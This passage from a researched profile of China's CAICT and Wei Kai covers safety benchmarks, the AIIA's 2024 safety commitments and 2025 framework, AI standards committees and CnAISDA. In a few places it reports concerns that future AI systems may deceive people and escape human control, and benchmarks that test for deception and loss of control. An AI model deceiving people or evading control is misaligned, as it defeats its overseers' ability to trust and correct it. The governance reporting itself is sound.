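CAICT has not publicly named the models that failed its safety questions, but the AIIA's FactTesting benchmark, which measures capabilities, has named leading models. According to Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal About China's Large Language Models?* (2025), Baidu's Wenxin 4.5 and Wenxin X1 were among the leaders in the benchmark's first-quarter results for 2025, which Baidu publicised.

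Wei's argument also depends on the tester being independent enough to report unfavorable results. CAICT does not sell the models, so it is a third party in the ordinary sense. But it has the same conflict of interest here as in its blockchain testing, because its ministry promotes the AI industry and a committee of the AIIA helped produce the benchmark.

The coding results are some evidence that CAICT will publish unfavourable findings. It rated 11 of the 15 models as medium or high risk, and all came from prominent Chinese developers. These models were open-source, so CAICT could probably test them without asking the companies for access. The results are therefore weaker evidence of what it would publish if it needed a company's cooperation.

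In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote that "the quality and nature of these evaluations is sometimes unclear", referring to tests by CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The tests covered problems ranging from outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The remark is brief and does not single out CAICT, but it applies well to the anonymous scores of 2024.

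CAICT's later publications address part of this criticism, though not necessarily in response to the paper. In November 2025, CAICT clarified the nature of the tests, explaining that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. Outsiders can also examine the full coding results, but to judge the benchmark's quality they would still need sample questions, the marking rules and some measure of how often different testers agree.

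MWC Shanghai's listing for the June 2025 manufacturing summit and Yicai's item on the AsiaInfo Security visit do not include Wei's arguments, so they do not show whether he has changed his mind since the Shanghai forum.

CAICT's priorities have broadened since then. Wei stressed societal ethics and red lines in 2024, and by 2026 the benchmark also covered deception, loss of control and agents. Concordia AI's account of Benchmark 2.0 does not mention Wei playing any part in the revision.

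## The AI Industry Alliance, its safety commitments and AI standards

CAICT does much of its work with companies through the AIIA, the industry alliance whose secretariat it houses. This lets CAICT try out rules on the companies that would have to follow them, though the alliance cannot fine companies or stop them from releasing models.

### Wei's post in the alliance

In June 2025, MWC Shanghai listed Wei as head of the AIIA's "Overall Group" (总体组). *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a page from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, calls him chair of the "General Working Group", evidently another translation of 总体组. There is no public description of his duties, and it is not known when he took the post.

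In Chinese alliances and standards bodies, a 总体组 usually plans the overall programme and coordinates the specialised groups. If the AIIA's does the same, Wei helps decide which projects the alliance takes up and which group handles them, but has less influence over the wording of any one text. Yu Xiaohui, then CAICT's president, held the more senior post of secretary-general in July 2025. It is unclear who has held it since he moved to MIIT in September 2026.

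The Dialogues page lists Wei near Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI start-up Stepfun. Zhu signed the statement from the Dialogues' July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a warning that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. Wei may have attended the meeting, but he is not on the incomplete list of signatories in Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, an account of that month's World AI Conference.

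The alliance's pledges can be an early sign of regulation. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) describes how AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted an industry self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020. He argues that this work laid the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The work was probably one influence among several, but companies have good reason to help draft a pledge if a ministry may later borrow from it.

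CAICT staff and member companies can agree on a technical specification, such as a test method, within the alliance and start using it at once. To make it an official industry standard, they have to take it to a standards body, and a ministry has to approve it.

### The commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the AI Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The others were Ant Group, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, 4Paradigm, 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign.

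The AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. CAICT and its partners revised the text in July 2025 and added a seventh.

| Subject | What signatories promised in 2024 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Put a named leader in charge, set risk baselines, manage risks throughout a system's life | Minor wording |
| Model testing | Have experts attack a model to find its weaknesses before each release or update; test large models for fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Minor wording |
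| Data | Detect tampering with training data; encrypt business data and restrict access to it | Minor wording |
| Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, simulate break-ins, prepare for incidents | Minor wording |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | No change |
| Research | Study risks such as bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; share the findings | Drops these examples; adds the abuse of AI in high-risk settings |
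| International cooperation | None | Join global discussions, share experience of managing risks, teach AI skills |

The commitments are not legally binding. They set no deadlines or penalties, and each company chooses its own risk baseline. A signatory promises to test a model before release, but not to withhold it if the tests go badly. Outsiders could easily check some of the promises, such as whether a company has put somebody in charge of safety, but it is much harder for them to judge whether its risk baseline is "realistic".

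The closest foreign equivalent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer sees good reason to believe that the Chinese text drew on the Seoul one, because the promises are similar and the wording is sometimes identical. The main difference is that companies in Seoul agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to decide what they would do if a model crossed them. The Chinese text covers data and infrastructure more fully and has a specific line on open-source models, where Chinese developers are strong.

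Singer suggests that China's government may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to help the economy. This is plausible, but the drafters have not explained the omission. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, so at least three of the 17 companies had promised elsewhere to set thresholds. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, and that compliance in the rest of the world was patchy.

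The AIIA's commitments may influence companies in China more than their wording suggests. CAICT belongs to MIIT, tests the companies' products and helps draft their standards, so a company that signed and then ignored CAICT's requests would be taking a risk. This pressure is probably more likely to make a company submit a form than delay a valuable product.

### The framework of July 2025

Yu Xiaohui led the release of the revised text on 26 July 2025, at a World AI Conference session in Shanghai hosted by the safety network CnAISDA. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another research body under MIIT, joined him. CnAISDA's members launched the text as the *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), or China AI safety commitments framework, with CAICT leading the work.

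The sixth commitment now includes preventing risks "in frontier fields", but Concordia AI points out that the commitment does not define those fields. The new promises are about people abusing AI, which fits Yu's warning at the same session about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

However, the revised framework is weaker than the 2024 text on loss of human control. The revision removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the 2024 text came to mentioning that risk. The new heading is broad enough to cover it, but a company could keep every specific promise under that heading without studying the problem.

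It is also unclear who has agreed to the framework. Companies made the 2024 commitments, but the framework's opening is written on behalf of CnAISDA's members, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks. CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies to carry out the framework. In January 2026, however, it was still reporting the companies' progress on the original six commitments, and it gave no figures for the seventh.

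There is no evidence that Wei helped draft or approved either text, though he may well have done so given his two posts. His name does not appear in either one, in CAICT's announcement of the framework, or in the accounts by Singer and Concordia AI, and he has made no known public statement about them. The earliest dated evidence of his AIIA post is from June 2025, so he may not have led the Overall Group when the first companies signed.

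### Disclosure and verification

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT soon asked the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

The results appeared that July on a CAICT and AIIA website, which describes 43 practices on subjects such as safety teams, attack testing and emergency response. By then Honor, vivo, ZTE and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had also signed, bringing the total to 22. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025 年）*, gives the same total and says that 18 companies had disclosed their work.

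An 82% response rate is good for a voluntary scheme in its first year, but the disclosures are thin. Concordia AI called them "relatively generic" and found that they gave no detailed insight into individual companies. If each of the 43 practices came from a single company, the average would be fewer than three per company, across six commitments. Some practices probably describe what several companies do, in which case a reader cannot tell how well any one company is keeping its commitments.

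Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments, but CAICT's total of 22 is correct only if it still counts all 17 original companies, including DeepSeek. Both could be right if DeepSeek remained a signatory but was one of the four that disclosed nothing.

Nobody is known to have checked the disclosures independently. When CAICT released the framework, it said it would use "test verification" as well as disclosure to implement it. Six months later, its governance report still described such testing as a future step. The report suggested controlled trials and work with third parties, partly to verify companies' disclosures. It also cited a Singapore project in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested within a common framework and the organisers published reports.

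CAICT acknowledged that different institutions' test results were hard to compare because the industry had no common test methods, datasets or measures. CAICT could still make simpler checks without waiting for an agreed benchmark, such as confirming that a company has a safety team or asking to see the test report for its latest model.

### Wei's offices in AI standards

Wei is secretary-general of MIIT's technical committee for AI standards (MIIT/TC1). He held the post by 31 December 2025, when he reported on the committee's first year to a meeting of more than 500 people in Beijing, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. This is probably his most influential position in AI standards, because the committee prepares standards for a ministry to approve.

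MIIT announced the committee in December 2024. The ministry's founding plan placed the secretariat at CAICT, which must provide it with working conditions and funding. This is probably why Wei, a CAICT director, became secretary-general, although the date of his appointment is not public. Zheng Zhiming, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chairs the committee, and Wang Yuntao of CAICT runs the secretariat's office. A secretary-general normally organises the work and makes sure drafts progress, much as a Rapporteur does at ITU.

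The committee originally had 41 members. According to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024), they included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, all of which signed the safety commitments later that month. Wei put the wider network at more than 800 organisations, in eight working groups.

He also gave figures for the standards in progress as of 30 December 2025:

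- 88 had passed review by a working group
- 52 were awaiting approval by the ministry
- 22 were awaiting final approval
- 18 were still under research

These categories may overlap, so adding them up could count some items twice. None of them is a count of published standards. The committee evidently produced many drafts in its first year, but it is unclear how many it had finished.

Safety is one of the committee's five main areas. It published a draft plan for safety standards in March 2025 and the final version in July. Concordia AI found that the draft included standards on risk classification, agent safety and model interpretability (how far people can understand how models work). The draft allowed two to three years to complete them, so most would be due in 2027 or 2028.

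CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, which covers a company's organisation, procedures and controls. Its subject is close to that of the AIIA's first commitment. If MIIT approves the standard, testers will have more precise criteria for checking companies. Approval would not necessarily make the commitment compulsory, because under Chinese law industry standards are generally voluntary and only national standards can be mandatory.

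A planned standard covers the testing of robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. As with its blockchain work, CAICT started product tests without waiting for the standard to be approved. By the end of 2025 the committee had finalised the draft for approval, and ITU-T's Study Group 21 had begun work on an international version. Wei's institute had already organised a first round of tests based on the draft, and six companies had completed it. The tests covered nine real-world scenarios and seven "ontology types", probably a mistranslation of the Chinese term for robot bodies. Wei's part in the draft is not documented.

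MIIT/TC1 works alongside older standards bodies. The AI committee of the China Communications Standards Association has done early research on standards since 2018 for industries such as telecommunications, finance and cars. SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* reports that the two committees coordinate their first review of drafts and have divided up the work. SESEC also sees potential for competition between MIIT/TC1 and the national AI standards committee, SAC/SC42, which had developed more than 80 standards by July 2025 and has strong links to the main international committee on AI.

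Wei's other AI standards post is at the World Internet Conference, where he co-leads the standards programme with John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association. In November 2025 the programme published the *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a survey of AI standards around the world. Wei is better described as the survey's co-leader than as its author, because he was not on the seven-person writing team. Five of the team's members, including Hu Naying, came from his institute. The contributors included staff from ITU, Britain's national standards body, Huawei and Alibaba.

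The survey found that safety standards were taking longer than technical ones, partly because countries govern AI differently and need more time to agree. It also found that many developing countries lacked the money and expertise to have much influence on international standards. The survey is a research report and creates no standards. Wei edited the blockchain Recommendation at ITU, but no published AI standard can be credited to him by name.

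### CnAISDA

CAICT is one of the eight institutions that founded CnAISDA, which debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. The others are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and CCID.

Elmgren and colleagues list Wei among the leading figures on CnAISDA's website. His role there is unclear. Just before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found ten "experts" on the site but no description of their roles. The speaker on the Paris programme was Wei Liang, a CAICT vice president, who is easy to confuse with Wei Kai in English-language accounts.

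In their Carnegie paper of June 2025, Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main purpose was to represent China in international discussions of AI and that it also advised the government. It did not appear to be set up to test models itself, although CAICT and other members tested models. It also seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. Singer and colleagues thought a network suited the government because the government did not have to choose one institution over its rivals. In October they reported that CnAISDA still lacked dedicated staff and a budget.

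The Chinese participants also describe CnAISDA as a network and China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but they give it broader aims. At the launch, Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, said it brought together China's leading expertise on AI development and safety. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, said its concerns included today's applications and future risks. A document that CnAISDA circulated in Paris called for warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human existence, and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading.

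In July 2026, the Institute for AI International Governance wrote in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* that CnAISDA would continue to advance research on evaluating frontier AI, promote safety standards and represent China abroad. The mention of research could mean that CnAISDA's role has grown since the Carnegie paper, or that it counts its members' research as its own.

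The Carnegie paper left open what ties CnAISDA had to the government. CnAISDA's session at the World AI Conference in July 2025 partly settled this. Huo Fupeng, an official from China's economic planning commission, said there that the founders had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", but he did not say which department was responsible for it.
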